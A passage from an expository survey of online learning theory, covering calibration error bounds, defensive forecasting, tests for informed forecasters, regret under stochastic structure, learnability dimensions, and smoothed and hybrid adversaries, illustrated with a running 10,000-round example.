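*Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trade-off in choosing the number of permitted forecasts, $m$. Rounding adds about $T/m$ to the total error. Chance errors add about $\sqrt{mT}$, because more permitted forecasts leave fewer rounds for each. The two are equal when $m=T^{1/3}$, and the total error is then of order $T^{2/3}$. In the running example, this makes $m$ about 22.

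Fair coin tosses show that the calibration error must be at least of order $\sqrt T$. For over two decades, nobody improved on this lower bound or on the upper bound of order $T^{2/3}$. Qiao and Valiant raised the lower bound in 2021. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) then improved both bounds in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, reducing the upper bound to $T^{2/3-\varepsilon}$ for some small positive $\varepsilon$ that they did not calculate. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below $2/3$ in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*.

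| Bound | Source | Exponent of $T$ | Size at $T=10{,}000$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Fair coin tosses | 0.5 | 100 |
| Lower | Qiao and Valiant | 0.528 | 129 |
| Lower | Dagan and colleagues | 0.54389 | 150 |
| Upper | Dai and Fishelson | 0.66294 | 449 |
| Upper | Classical result of 1998 | 0.66667 | 464 |

The last column gives only a rough idea of scale, since the constants could easily outweigh the differences between rows. The true exponent is still unknown. The lower bound of Dagan and colleagues holds even when the adversary is oblivious, meaning that it does not see the forecasts.

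The recent progress comes from a board game that Qiao and Valiant invented and Dagan and colleagues extended. One player points at an empty cell in a row that starts out empty. The other removes any minuses to the left of that cell and any pluses to its right, then puts a plus or a minus in it. The first player wants many signs left at the end, and the second wants few.

The cells represent forecast values, ordered from low to high, and the signs represent accumulated errors. A plus means it has rained too often after forecasts near that value. Suppose it has rained too often on the 60% days and today's true chance is 55%. The forecaster can say 60% today, which is slightly too high and so reduces the surplus of rainy days. This is why a pointer to a lower cell lets the other player remove a plus. Dagan and colleagues found a way to place signs that leaves fewer on the board than earlier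 bounds required, and converted it into a forecasting method.

Their conversion used the minimax theorem, so it did not give a usable algorithm. Zhang supplied one in July 2026. Its running time grows roughly as $T^{7/2}$, and 10,000 rounds would take something like $10^{15}$ steps.

Some of the difficulty arises because the usual calibration measure groups only identical forecasts. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day for $T$ days, when it rains on half of them. The calibration error is zero. Adding a different tiny amount to each forecast barely changes the forecasts, but it puts each day in its own group and raises the error to about $T/2$. Smooth calibration error avoids this jump by pooling nearby forecasts, with weights that change gradually with the forecast value.

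The best guarantee for smooth calibration error is of order $\sqrt T$. Qiao and Zheng proved the upper bound in 2024, and Ji and Gu completed the lower bound in November 2026. Fair coin flips don't force an error this large, because after too much rain a forecaster can raise the next few forecasts slightly above 50% and cancel the surplus while adding almost no error. Ji and Gu's opponent responds to a surplus by making rain more likely. To reduce the surplus, the forecaster must then announce chances even higher than the true ones, and those forecasts are miscalibrated. If the surplus reaches $\sqrt T/3$, about 33 in the running example, the opponent makes it rain every day from then on, so the surplus can never shrink.

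### Defensive forecasting

Deterministic forecasts can achieve smooth calibration. Vovk and colleagues introduced a method for this called defensive forecasting, in which the forecaster chooses each forecast so that the next error cannot add to the accumulated error. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) develops the method from a very simple case.

Suppose the only aim is for the average forecast to match the overall frequency of rain. Let $y_t$ be 1 if it rains and 0 if not, let $e_t=y_t-p_t$ be the error on day $t$, and let $S_t=e_1+\dots+e_t$ be the accumulated error. Each day, the square of the accumulated error changes by

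$$S_t^2-S_{t-1}^2=e_t^2+2\,e_t\,S_{t-1}.$$

The forecaster can keep the last term from being positive. If $S_{t-1}$ is positive, a forecast of 1 makes $e_t$ zero or negative. If $S_{t-1}$ is negative, a forecast of 0 makes $e_t$ zero or positive. If $S_{t-1}$ is zero, any forecast works, so the forecaster can say 0. The other term, $e_t^2$, is at most 1, so $S_T^2\le T$, and the average forecast is within $1/\sqrt T$ of the frequency of rain.

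In fact the rule does much better. The first forecast is 0, so the accumulated error is $S_1=y_1$. This is 1 if the first day is wet and 0 if it is dry, and the next forecast takes the same value. So $p_2=y_1$, which gives $S_2=y_1+y_2-y_1=y_2$. The same thing happens every day after that, so from the second day on, the rule copies the previous outcome. Its accumulated error after $T$ days is $y_T$, which is 0 or 1, so the average forecast matches the overall frequency to within $1/T$.

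This holds even if the opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, because the calculation works for any outcomes at all. But look at what the rule does when dry and wet days alternate:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Accumulated error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the first round, every forecast is as wrong as it can be. Over 10,000 rounds, the forecasts add up to 4,999 rainy days, close to the actual 5,000, even though 9,999 of them are wrong. The calibration error is also 9,999, because it almost always rains after a forecast of 0 and never after a forecast of 1.

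To get calibration as well, the forecaster has to keep track of errors near each forecast value separately. Let $K(p,p_s)$ be a weight that is large when two forecasts are close together and falls off smoothly as they move apart. Then

$$S_t(p)=\sum_{s<t}K(p,p_s)\,(y_s-p_s)$$

measures how far it has rained too often after forecasts near $p$. If this is positive for every $p$, the forecaster says 100%. If it is negative for every $p$, the forecaster says 0%. Otherwise there is some $p$ at which it is exactly zero, because it changes smoothly, and the forecaster says that. In all three cases $(y_t-p_t)S_t(p_t)$ cannot be positive, whatever the weather does. Perdomo and Recht show that a suitable choice of $K$ keeps the smooth calibration error below $\sqrt{2T}$, or about 141 in the running example, again even if the opponent sees the forecasts first.

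Dawid's stream still defeats this forecaster under the strict definition. Vovk and colleagues explain that the forecasts settle very close to 50%, and it rains whenever they are slightly below 50% but not when they are at or slightly above it. Anyone who reads the forecasts to a limited number of decimal places sees repeated forecasts of 50%, with rain about half the time.

A forecaster who wants strict calibration can round these forecasts at random. For example, a forecast of 63% becomes 60% with probability 0.7 and 70% with probability 0.3, so its average is unchanged. With about $T^{1/3}$ permitted values, this gives the classical error of order $T^{2/3}$. The opponent may see the forecast before rounding but not the random draw.

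The method can also produce sensible-looking forecasts. Vovk and colleagues ran a version of it on 1,000 random bits, and it gave almost the same probabilities as a standard rule based on the running frequency of ones. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change. After the second, they rose again but stayed around 50% for a while.

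### Can a test identify a forecaster who knows something?

The copying rule shows how easily a forecaster can pass a test without knowing anything. Perdomo and Recht give an even starker example. Suppose a forecaster must name a temperature each day so that the actual temperature is lower on 90% of days. The forecaster can achieve this exactly, without ever looking at a thermometer, by naming an absurdly high number on nine days out of ten and an absurdly low one on the tenth.

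One response is to add more checks. On a stream that repeats two dry days and then two wet days, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated both overall and on odd and even days separately, but it fails on days that follow two dry ones, which are always wet. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a single randomised method can pass any countable collection of such checks in the long run, whatever the stream, including the collection of all checks that a computer program can carry out.

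In the same year Alvaro Sandroni proved a result about tests in general. As Foster and Vohra state it in their survey, it has these conditions:

- The test gives a verdict after a fixed number of rounds, using only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes.
- Someone who forecasts the true probabilities passes with high probability, say 95%, whatever those probabilities are.
- The forecaster knows the test and may randomise.

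Under these conditions, some forecasting method passes the test with at least 95% probability on every stream, even if the forecaster does not know how the stream arises. The proof uses the minimax argument again. A forecaster who was told the true probabilities could announce them and pass, so some randomised strategy must pass without being told them. Keeping the test secret does not necessarily prevent this, because the forecaster can treat the secret test as a random choice among known tests, and that random choice is itself a test of the same kind.

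Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests with no fixed end, which must fail a bad forecaster in finite time but may need the whole infinite stream to pass a good one. An ignorant forecaster can still pass if the test uses only the forecasts made on the stream that occurred. Eran Shmaya later showed that the result holds even if the test may need the whole infinite stream to fail a forecaster.

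Foster and Vohra also describe tests to which these results don't apply, because each test drops one of the conditions. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg's test examines the whole forecasting algorithm, including its forecasts for events that never happened. Olszewski and Sandroni found a test of this type that fails every ignorant forecaster in finite time, but it can take so long that it has little practical use.

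Limits on computing power may also keep an ignorant forecaster from passing a test. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a test that reads the outcomes as a large number followed by its possible factors. A forecaster fails if the factors are correct but the forecasts gave them little probability. To pass, an ignorant forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which probably no efficient algorithm can do. Checking the factors only requires multiplication. The method in Sandroni's theorem still exists, but it may take far too long to run.

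A tester can also make assumptions about the data. Nabil Al-Najjar, Sandroni and two colleagues assume that a forecaster can learn the stream's long-run behaviour from data, and that new evidence eventually makes little difference to forecasts of the distant future. In their test, the forecaster names a date by which he or she will have learned enough to predict future frequencies precisely. Only an informed forecaster can pass. If the stream does not meet the assumptions, however, the test may reject someone who knows the true probabilities.

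Comparing several forecasters is often more practical. Feinberg and Colin Stewart check whether each forecaster remains calibrated on the days when the others made a particular forecast. If one of them knows the true probabilities, an ignorant rival cannot be sure of passing, because passing depends on forecasts the rival cannot predict. Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein found a test that identifies, within a fixed time, which of two experts is informed. Both methods require at least one informed forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if no forecaster knows the true probabilities, all of them can pass a comparative test on any data without coordinating.

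## How much better can a predictor do when the stream has structure?

Random data are easier to predict than adversarial data only if past rounds reveal something about later ones. For example, one expert may really be better than the rest, or a fixed rule may connect the side information to the outcome. The coin tosses that force a regret of about 88 on every predictor are i.i.d., but no expert is better than any other, so luck alone decides which one does best.

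### When one expert is better than the rest

Suppose the losses are i.i.d. over rounds, the best of the 16 experts is wrong 40% of the time and the other 15 are wrong 50% of the time. The gap, meaning the difference in average loss between the best expert and the second best, is then 0.1. A short argument shows that follow the leader soon settles on the best expert. Write $\Delta$ for the gap and $N$ for the number of experts:

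1. After $t$ rounds, a worse expert is on average $\Delta t$ mistakes behind. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that luck has made up the whole difference is at most $e^{-t\Delta^2/2}$.
2. The probability that any of the 15 worse experts is level or ahead is at most 15 times that. This is about 10% after 1,000 rounds and less than 0.1% after 2,000.
3. For the first $2\ln(N-1)/\Delta^2$ rounds, about 540, this bound is above 1 and tells us nothing, so we assume that the predictor follows a worse expert throughout. After that, the probabilities shrink geometrically and add up to about $2/\Delta^2$, or 200 more rounds.
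4. Each round with a worse expert costs $\Delta$ on average, so the expected regret is at most about

$$\Delta\left(\frac{2\ln(N-1)}{\Delta^2}+\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\right)=\frac{2\ln(N-1)+2}{\Delta}\approx 74.$$

The result depends on $(\ln N)/\Delta$, which is about 28 here before the constants, and not on the number of rounds. The calculation compares the predictor with the expert who is best on average. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) shows that comparing it with the luckiest expert in hindsight adds at most $1.1/\Delta$, or 11. The total of 85 is only modestly better than Hedge's worst-case 118 over 10,000 rounds, but over a million rounds it is still 85, while the worst-case bound rises to about 1,180. With a smaller gap, the advantage takes longer to appear. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound for follow the leader is below 118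 only if the gap is more than about 0.07.

Hedge can also exploit a gap if its learning rate falls over time. Mourtada and Gaïffas set the rate in round $t$ to $2\sqrt{(\ln N)/t}$ and prove that the expected regret against the best expert on average is at most $(4\ln N+25)/\Delta$. In the first $8\ln N/\Delta^2$ rounds, about 2,200 here, noise can still make a worse expert look best, but the worst-case bound for those rounds is about 78. After that, each worse expert is very likely to be at least $\Delta t/2$ behind, and Hedge then follows it at most $e^{-\Delta\sqrt{t\ln N}}$ times as often as the best expert. These ratios shrink fast enough that their sum over all later rounds is finite.

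The constants are loose. In the running example the bound is 361, which improves on the same algorithm's worst-case bound only after about 47,000 rounds. Actual regret seems to be much lower. Mourtada and Gaïffas simulated ten experts with a gap of 0.1, and the regret of this version of Hedge levelled off close to that of follow the leader. They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order $(\ln N)/\Delta$ on some i.i.d. stream with a gap of at least $\Delta$, though with a constant of only 1/256.

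A fixed learning rate loses most of the benefit of structure. Suppose one expert is always right and the other 15 are always wrong. Follow the leader makes at most one mistake, and Hedge with a falling rate makes about two on average. Hedge with a fixed rate of 0.047, the best choice for the worst case over 10,000 rounds, makes about 59 because it drops the bad experts slowly even when the best expert is obvious. With the fixed rate set for a million rounds, it makes about 590. Restarting with a doubled guess of the stream's length also loses most of the benefit, because each restart discards the record of past mistakes.

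Even the falling rate can be too low. If 15 experts each lose exactly 0.0083 more than the best one in every round, follow the leader finds the best expert after one round, and its regret is less than 0.01. Hedge with the falling rate still has a regret of at least 28 over 10,000 rounds, because its weights depend on the size of a lead but not on how steady the lead is.

If two experts tie for best, there is no gap, and regret grows like $\sqrt T$ again for every predictor. If the losses are not random, follow the leader loses its guarantee, and its regret can be almost 5,000, as on the alternating losses. The regret of Hedge with the falling rate never exceeds $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, about 167 here, on any stream. Hedge can also benefit from a gap without full independence, as long as in each round, given everything that has happened so far, the same expert has an expected loss at least $\Delta$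 below the others.

### Learning a rule from examples

The comparison class often contains infinitely many rules, which makes a bound containing $\ln N$ useless. Suppose an examiner passes every exam with a mark at or above a secret pass mark between 0 and 1. In each round the predictor sees a mark, says "pass" or "fail", and then learns the result. The comparison class contains one rule for each possible pass mark. The rule that uses the examiner's pass mark is always right, so regret is the number of mistakes the predictor makes.

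An adversary who chooses the marks can make the predictor wrong every time. The adversary always presents the midpoint of the range in which the pass mark could still lie, then announces the opposite of the prediction:

| Round | Mark | Prediction | Result | Remaining range for the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | pass | fail | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | fail | pass | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | fail | pass | 0.5 to 0.625 |
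| 4 | 0.5625 | pass | fail | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

The range of possible pass marks halves each round but never vanishes, so some pass mark always fits all the results. After 10,000 rounds the predictor has made 10,000 mistakes. A predictor that randomises still makes 5,000 on average, because the adversary can decide each result by tossing a coin. An oblivious adversary can do this too, by tossing all the coins before the first round.

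If the marks are i.i.d., the same problem is very easy. Let the predictor say "pass" only when a script with the same mark or a lower one has already passed. It is then wrong only when the new script passes with a lower mark than any earlier pass. Each of the first $t$ scripts is equally likely to be the lowest pass so far, so the probability of a mistake in round $t$ is at most $1/t$. The expected number of mistakes in 10,000 rounds is at most

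$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{10{,}000}\approx 9.8,$$

which grows like $\ln T$. This holds for every distribution of marks, and the predictor doesn't need to know the distribution.

Two measures of the size of a class of rules explain the difference. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. For pass marks it is 1, because a single script marked 0.5 can pass or fail depending on the rule, but no rule passes a script marked 0.3 and fails one marked 0.7.

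The Littlestone dimension lets each input depend on the earlier answers. The adversary's plan is a tree, which might start at 0.5 and branch to 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer. The dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every path fits some rule in the class. It is infinite for pass marks. When it is a finite number $d$, *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) shows that one algorithm makes at most $d$ mistakes on any stream that some rule in the class fits perfectly. An adversary can force any deterministic predictor to make $d$ mistakes, and any randomised predictor to make at least $d/2$ on average.

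Dawid and Tewari (2020), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, compare what is learnable in the two settings. On i.i.d. data, a predictor can bring its excess loss per round down to zero, at a rate that holds for every distribution, exactly when the VC dimension is finite. Follow the leader, which they call empirical risk minimisation, then achieves this. Against an adversary, the condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, and follow the leader can fail even when this is met. Both results hold even if no rule fits the data perfectly.

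The adversary's power in the exam example comes mostly from choosing the marks one at a time. If the adversary must announce all 10,000 marks before the first round but can still choose each result as the game goes on, the possible pass marks produce at most 10,001 patterns of results, so the halving algorithm makes at most 13 mistakes. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) shows that the adversary can still force about $\log_2 T$ mistakes, which is also 13. Wu and colleagues prove Sauer's lemma, the counting result behind the upper bound: for a class with a finite VC dimension, the number of patterns on $T$ inputs grows no faster than a power of $T$.

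The adversary also needs unlimited precision, because it uses marks with thousands of binary digits. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) proves that the Littlestone dimension lies between the VC dimension and $\log_2$ of the number of rules. If examiners record marks to ten decimal places, there are about ten billion rules, so the halving algorithm makes at most 33 mistakes.

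| How the marks arise | Mistakes by a good deterministic predictor in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| i.i.d. | at most 9.8 on average |
| Adversary announces them all in advance | at most 13 |
| Adversary picks them one at a time, to ten decimal places | at most 33 |
| Adversary picks them one at a time, with unlimited precision | up to 10,000 |

Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, describe classes with a finite Littlestone dimension as "somewhat contrived". That seems too harsh for a rule with one adjustable number, because real measurements have limited precision. The description is fairer for large models. With 1,000 adjustable numbers of ten decimal places each, the same calculation gives a bound of over 33,000 mistakes, which guarantees nothing for a stream of 10,000 rounds.

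A predictor can sometimes guarantee a finite number of mistakes without a limit fixed in advance. Suppose marks are whole numbers with no upper limit. The predictor can predict "fail" until the first pass, say at a mark of 1,000, and then use halving on the 1,000 pass marks that remain possible. Nobody can bound the number of mistakes in advance, because the first pass could come at any mark. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) shows that a predictor can guarantee a finite number of mistakes in this sense exactly when the class has no infinitely deep tree, even if it has finite trees of every depth.

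When the i.i.d. assumption is false, the bound of 9.8 no longer applies, but the number of mistakes depends on whether new cases keep falling where the predictor is unsure. If the marks rise from year to year, the rule above makes only one mistake. Difficult cases can also accumulate without an adversary. People tend to settle clear legal disputes out of court, so judges see mostly doubtful ones. An engineer looking for the load at which a cable breaks will test near the middle of the uncertain range, as the adversary does.

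### Streams with memory

Assuming that the stream is random does not help unless the kind of randomness is restricted. Dawid and Tewari also ask which classes are learnable when the data may come from any probability distribution over whole streams, with any dependence between rounds. They find that these are again the classes with a finite Littlestone dimension. The adversary who picks midpoints and tosses coins for the results is itself a random process, so any theory that covers all random processes must cover it too.

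Most applied work therefore assumes much more, often that the data are i.i.d. Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, recalls that Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day for five thousand years. Laplace treated sunrises as independent, which they plainly are not. Ryabko complains that people still choose models for convenience, although a guarantee proved for a model need not hold for data that do not fit the model.

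Theorists who allow for memory usually assume the process is stationary and ergodic, meaning that a single long record shows all of its long-run behaviour. A stream made by picking one of two coins with different biases at random and then tossing it forever is stationary but not ergodic, because the record never includes tosses of the other coin. This matters little for prediction, since only the coin in use affects the outcomes.

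If each outcome depends only on the last few, a predictor can find every earlier occasion with the same recent past and use how often each outcome followed. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, explain that for data with finitely many values these frequencies converge to the true probabilities given those last few outcomes. If the dependence can reach back any distance, the predictor has to match longer and longer pasts, and matches quickly become scarce. In 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes, each pattern of three occurs about 1,250 times on average, but each pattern of twelve only two or three times.

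A good data compressor can also make predictions, because it gives shorter codes to more probable sequences and we can compute probabilities from the code lengths. To forecast rain, we compress the weather record once with "rain" added at the end and once with "dry". If the version with rain is three bits shorter, we estimate that rain is $2^3 = 8$ times as likely as dry weather. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (2008) proves that if the compressor approaches the best possible rate on every stationary ergodic source, the average error of these probabilities tends to zero on all such sources.

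There is no general rate at which this happens. A stream that repeats a pattern of 20,000 outcomes forever, starting from a random point in the pattern, is stationary and ergodic. Anyone who knows the pattern can find their place in it within a few dozen rounds and then predict perfectly. But if coin tosses produced the pattern, a predictor that does not know it makes 5,000 mistakes on average in the first 10,000 rounds, because nothing has repeated yet. A longer pattern can delay success for as long as we like. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the running example, even if the stationarity assumption is true.

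The theorem concerns the average error, so it also allows occasional large errors. Györfi and colleagues give a short proof of a result by Bailey and Boris Ryabko: for every predictor, there is a stationary ergodic stream of zeros and ones on which, with probability at least 1/8, the forecast is wrong by at least 0.25 infinitely often. The stream comes from a hidden counter that starts at 0, rises to 2, and from then on is equally likely to rise by one or return to 0. Each height always produces the same outcome. When the counter reaches a new height, the predictor has no data on what the next height will produce. The builder of the stream can work out beforehand which forecast is more likely there and choose the outcome that makes it badly wrong. But each extra step takes about twice as long to reach, so only about six of these traps occur in 10,000 rounds, and the average error still tends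 to zero.

Assuming that a stream is only approximately stationary can be too weak to guarantee good prediction. Boris and Daniil Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process …*, prove that no single predictor succeeds on every stream for which some stationary model gives accurate long-run forecasts. Bayesian averaging works well for 16 models under logarithmic loss, but it can fail for much larger families. Daniil Ryabko shows that for some families too large to list, every such average can have regret that grows in proportion to $T$, even though another predictor has vanishing regret per round. He concludes that it is better to choose a family large enough to contain the true process, even if this means accepting some permanent loss.

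### Which streams allow learning at all?

*Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) asks whether one method can succeed by assuming only that learning is possible, an assumption anyone who tries to learn from a stream already makes. The inputs may follow any random process, and a fixed but unknown function determines each outcome from its input, without noise. The predictor succeeds if its average loss tends to zero for every such function.

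Hanneke found a condition that the inputs must meet. However the possible inputs are divided in advance into a list of separate regions, finite or infinite, the number of different regions the stream has visited must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Otherwise, the unknown function's outcome in each region could be the result of a coin toss, and the predictor would have to guess on a fixed share of the rounds forever.

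All i.i.d. and stationary inputs meet this condition, and so do some much less regular ones. If someone spends one day in Paris, two in Rome, four in Paris, eight in Rome and so on, the share of days spent in each city never settles, but a predictor only has to learn about two cities. Inputs that include the date fail the condition, because every round is in a new region and no predictor can learn an arbitrary function of the date. The adversary's midpoints in the exam example also fail. They are all fractions with a power of two as the denominator, so we can list them beforehand and give each its own region.

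Hanneke offered $1,000 for settling whether this condition is also sufficient, and $5,000 for settling whether one method works on every learnable stream. *Universal Online Learning with Bounded Loss* (2021) showed that it is enough to find such a method for yes-or-no outcomes, and Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, then proved that the answer to both questions is yes. The method is a small change to the nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the outcome of the most similar past input. The ordinary rule can fail because it may use one misleading example any number of times, so Blanchard's version deletes each example after its second use.

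These results require a limit on the loss in a single round. *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) shows that without one, learning is possible only on streams with finitely many different inputs, where memorising the outcomes is enough.

If a stream breaks Hanneke's condition, no method can learn every function on it, but a method may still learn the functions that matter. For example, if an outcome changes from "no" to "yes" once, on an unknown date, a predictor that repeats the last outcome makes only one mistake after the first day. In *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, Hanneke and Wang (2025) study which streams are learnable when the function must come from a restricted class. According to *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026), their work fully determines, for yes-or-no outcomes, the conditions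 under which one method can succeed on all such streams.

We cannot determine from the data whether a stream meets the condition. Hanneke proves that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably distinguish learnable streams from unlearnable ones, even with unlimited data. A stream that has stayed among familiar inputs for 10,000 rounds may still produce an unfamiliar input in every later round.

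## Which assumptions lie between random and adversarial data?

An adversary can do no more harm than the worst possible random process. Jacob Abernethy and co-authors showed this in 2009 for a broad family of prediction games, and theorists call the result minimax duality:

$$\min_{\text{predictors}}\max_{\text{adversaries}}\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}_T]=\max_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{p}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(p,y_t)\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big]-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(f_{i,t},y_t)\Big]$$

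On the left, the adversary may react to everything the predictor has done, while on the right the data come from a random process $P$, in which each item may depend on the earlier ones in any way. There, the predictor knows $P$ and makes the forecast with the lowest expected loss in every round. It still has some regret, because one of the experts will have done better by chance.

The proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem, as the proof about calibration did, but applies it one round at a time, from the last round back to the first. This replaces the adversary with a process that the predictor knows.

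A game of two rounds with the experts "always yes" and "always no" is small enough to check by hand. If both outcomes are fair coin tosses, every predictor makes one mistake on average. The better expert makes none if the tosses agree and one if they differ, so it averages half a mistake, and the expected regret is 0.5. By duality, some predictor should be able to hold every adversary to 0.5. One that does so tosses a coin in round 1 and repeats the first outcome in round 2:

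| Outcomes | Predictor's expected loss | Better expert's loss | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| yes, no | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| no, yes | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| no, no | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Over 10,000 rounds, coin tosses are again the worst process for these two experts, and the regret is about 40.

If an adversary amounts to a very bad random process, we can weaken it by ruling some processes out. Rakhlin and colleagues proved that the duality still holds when the adversary must pick each item's distribution from a permitted set, which may depend on earlier items but not on the forecasts. Some limits involve no probabilities, such as requiring each day's temperature to be within 15 degrees of the previous day's. A single larger jump would refute this limit, so it is easier to test than most of the limits that theorists study.

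### Random inputs with adversarial answers

A phone company wants to predict which customers will buy a new model. Lazaric and Munos (2012), in *Learning with stochastic inputs and adversarial outputs*, observe that the distribution of customers' ages and salaries hardly changes from month to month, but that their preferences can change abruptly when a competitor releases a product. They therefore assume that the inputs are i.i.d. from an unknown distribution while an oblivious adversary chooses the outputs. Researchers call this hybrid learning.

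Their method works in blocks of rounds, each twice as long as the last:

1. At the start of a block, it groups together all rules that give the same answers on every input so far.
2. It keeps one rule from each group. For a class with VC dimension $d$, there are at most $(en/d)^d$ groups after $n$ inputs.
3. It runs Hedge on these rules until the block ends.

Two rules that agreed on many past inputs will rarely disagree on future ones if the same distribution produces the past and future inputs. An adversary who chose the inputs could defeat the method by repeating one input, so that only two groups form, and then switching to others.

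The regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log T}$, but the published constants are large. For the exam example, in which a rule is a pass mark between 0 and 1, the bound is over 13,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, which guarantees nothing. Rakhlin and colleagues give a much tighter bound for a predictor that knows the distribution of the inputs. If the answers are coin tosses, the best pass mark in hindsight makes about 80 fewer mistakes than any predictor can expect to make. No other way of choosing the answers can force a regret of more than twice that, about 160. An adversary who also chooses the marks can force a regret of 5,000, so control over the inputs matters far more than control over the answers.

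Running time is a separate difficulty. With ten adjustable numbers instead of one, Lazaric and Munos's method may have to track about $10^{34}$ rules. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2026), in *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries*, say that existing methods with near-optimal regret take too long to run, while a fast method has regret that grows like $T^{3/4}$. "Fast" here assumes a routine that can find the best rule for any given set of data. Their own method is both fast and near-optimal in regret, but it requires the adversary to choose answers from a known, limited class of functions. According to Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, Buzaglo and Hazan have now removed that requirement, with regret of order $\sqrt{dT}(\log T)^{5/2}$. The logarithmic factor is about 250 at 10,000 rounds, so the guarantee is useful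 only for much longer streams.

The phone company can partly check the assumption by comparing this year's customers with last year's. A clear difference would refute it, but even without one, next year's customers may be different. This is likely if the company advertises only to people it expects to buy, because its predictions then affect who turns up.

### Smoothed adversaries

A smoothed adversary chooses a distribution $\mu_t$ for each input, and chance then draws the input from it. The distribution must not be too concentrated compared with a fixed base distribution $\mu_0$:

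$$\mu_t(B)\le\frac{\mu_0(B)}{\sigma}\quad\text{for every set of inputs }B.$$

The value of $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\sigma$ is 1, the inputs are i.i.d., and as $\sigma$ approaches 0, the restriction on the adversary disappears. If the base distribution spreads marks evenly between 0 and 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.01, the adversary can confine a mark to an interval of length 0.01 but no shorter.

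The idea comes from the study of algorithms, where Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used it to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice although it is extremely slow on some specially built problems. Adding a little random noise to those problems is enough to remove the slowdown.

Noise also spoils the adversary's strategy in the exam example, which depends on placing each mark exactly halfway along the remaining range. Suppose that after the adversary picks a mark, chance moves it up or down by as much as 0.005. The following argument is a version of one by Rakhlin and colleagues:

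1. Divide the marks from 0 to 1 into a trillion equal bins. Whatever the adversary aims at, the chance of hitting any particular bin is at most one in ten billion.
2. There are about 50 million pairs of rounds, so the chance that any two marks share a bin is at most 0.5%.
3. If no two marks share a bin, moving a pass mark to the edge of its bin changes its answer on at most one script. The trillion bin edges can therefore stand in for all possible pass marks.
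4. Hedge can treat these as a trillion experts. Its regret is at most $\sqrt{5{,}000\times\ln 10^{12}}$, or about 372. Adding one for step 3 gives 373.

Without the noise, the adversary could force a regret of 5,000. Very little noise is enough to prevent this, because the regret bound depends on the noise's width only through its logarithm. Rakhlin and colleagues' looser formula gives a bound of 912 for the noise in this example and about 2,300 for noise of width $10^{-100}$.

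The same approach works for every class with a finite VC dimension $d$. Blanchard and Kpotufe give a regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log T\log(T/\sigma)}$, or $d\log(T/\sigma)$ if some rule fits the data perfectly.

The assumption suits readings from an instrument whose noise nobody can control. A laboratory can check it by measuring the same object many times. This gives better evidence than the stream, which contains only one draw from each $\mu_t$ and so can't be used to estimate any of these distributions. We can still use the stream to refute a particular base distribution and $\sigma$. In the example with evenly spread marks, no more than about 10% of marks should fall in any interval of length 0.001 that we name beforehand. If half of them do, the assumption is false. The assumption is doubtful for spam because the sender controls every character and nothing adds noise afterwards.

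### The cost of not knowing the base distribution

The argument with the bins works because the predictor knows roughly where marks can fall and can prepare a list of rules. Most early work on smoothed adversaries assumed that the predictor knew the base distribution in this way. Statisticians rarely make this assumption about their data. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 drop it, which makes prediction much harder.

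The exam example again shows why. Let the examiner be honest, and let $\sigma$ be 0.01. Before the stream starts, the adversary tosses 1,000 coins and uses them to list 1,000 marks, each the midpoint of the range that the earlier tosses leave open for the pass mark. The tosses also fix a pass mark that agrees with all of them. The base distribution puts half its probability on a blank script, which always fails, and spreads the other half evenly over the 1,000 marks.

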